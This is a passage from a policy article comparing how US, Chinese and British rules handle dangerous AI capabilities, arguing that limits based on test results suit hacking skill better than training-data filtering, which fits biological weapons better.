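California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. A developer could include data filtering in its framework, but neither law requires it.

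The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on testing. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. Officials are to use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model with strong hacking skills could qualify even if its developer had never trained it on a hacking task.

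China has proposed something stricter. Baptista reports that draft export controls from October would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If officials treated publishing a model's weights as an export, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to limit hacking skill in open models. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced its cuts.

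Some politicians have begun to ask about training data. At a British parliamentary hearing with AISI in October, the MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on everything, and suggested that models for public services could be trained more narrowly.

A rule about training data would be a poor way to limit hacking. K3.1 Pro might well have satisfied a ban on cyber data, yet it scored 81% on Moonshot's test of exploiting software. A limit based on test results would cover such a model however it gained the skill. A filtering requirement makes more sense for biological weapons, because leaving out the data removes more of the ability and disadvantages fewer users. Regulators would still need to test open-weight models after deliberate retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a filtered model that passes an ordinary test can soon be retrained to regain the knowledge.
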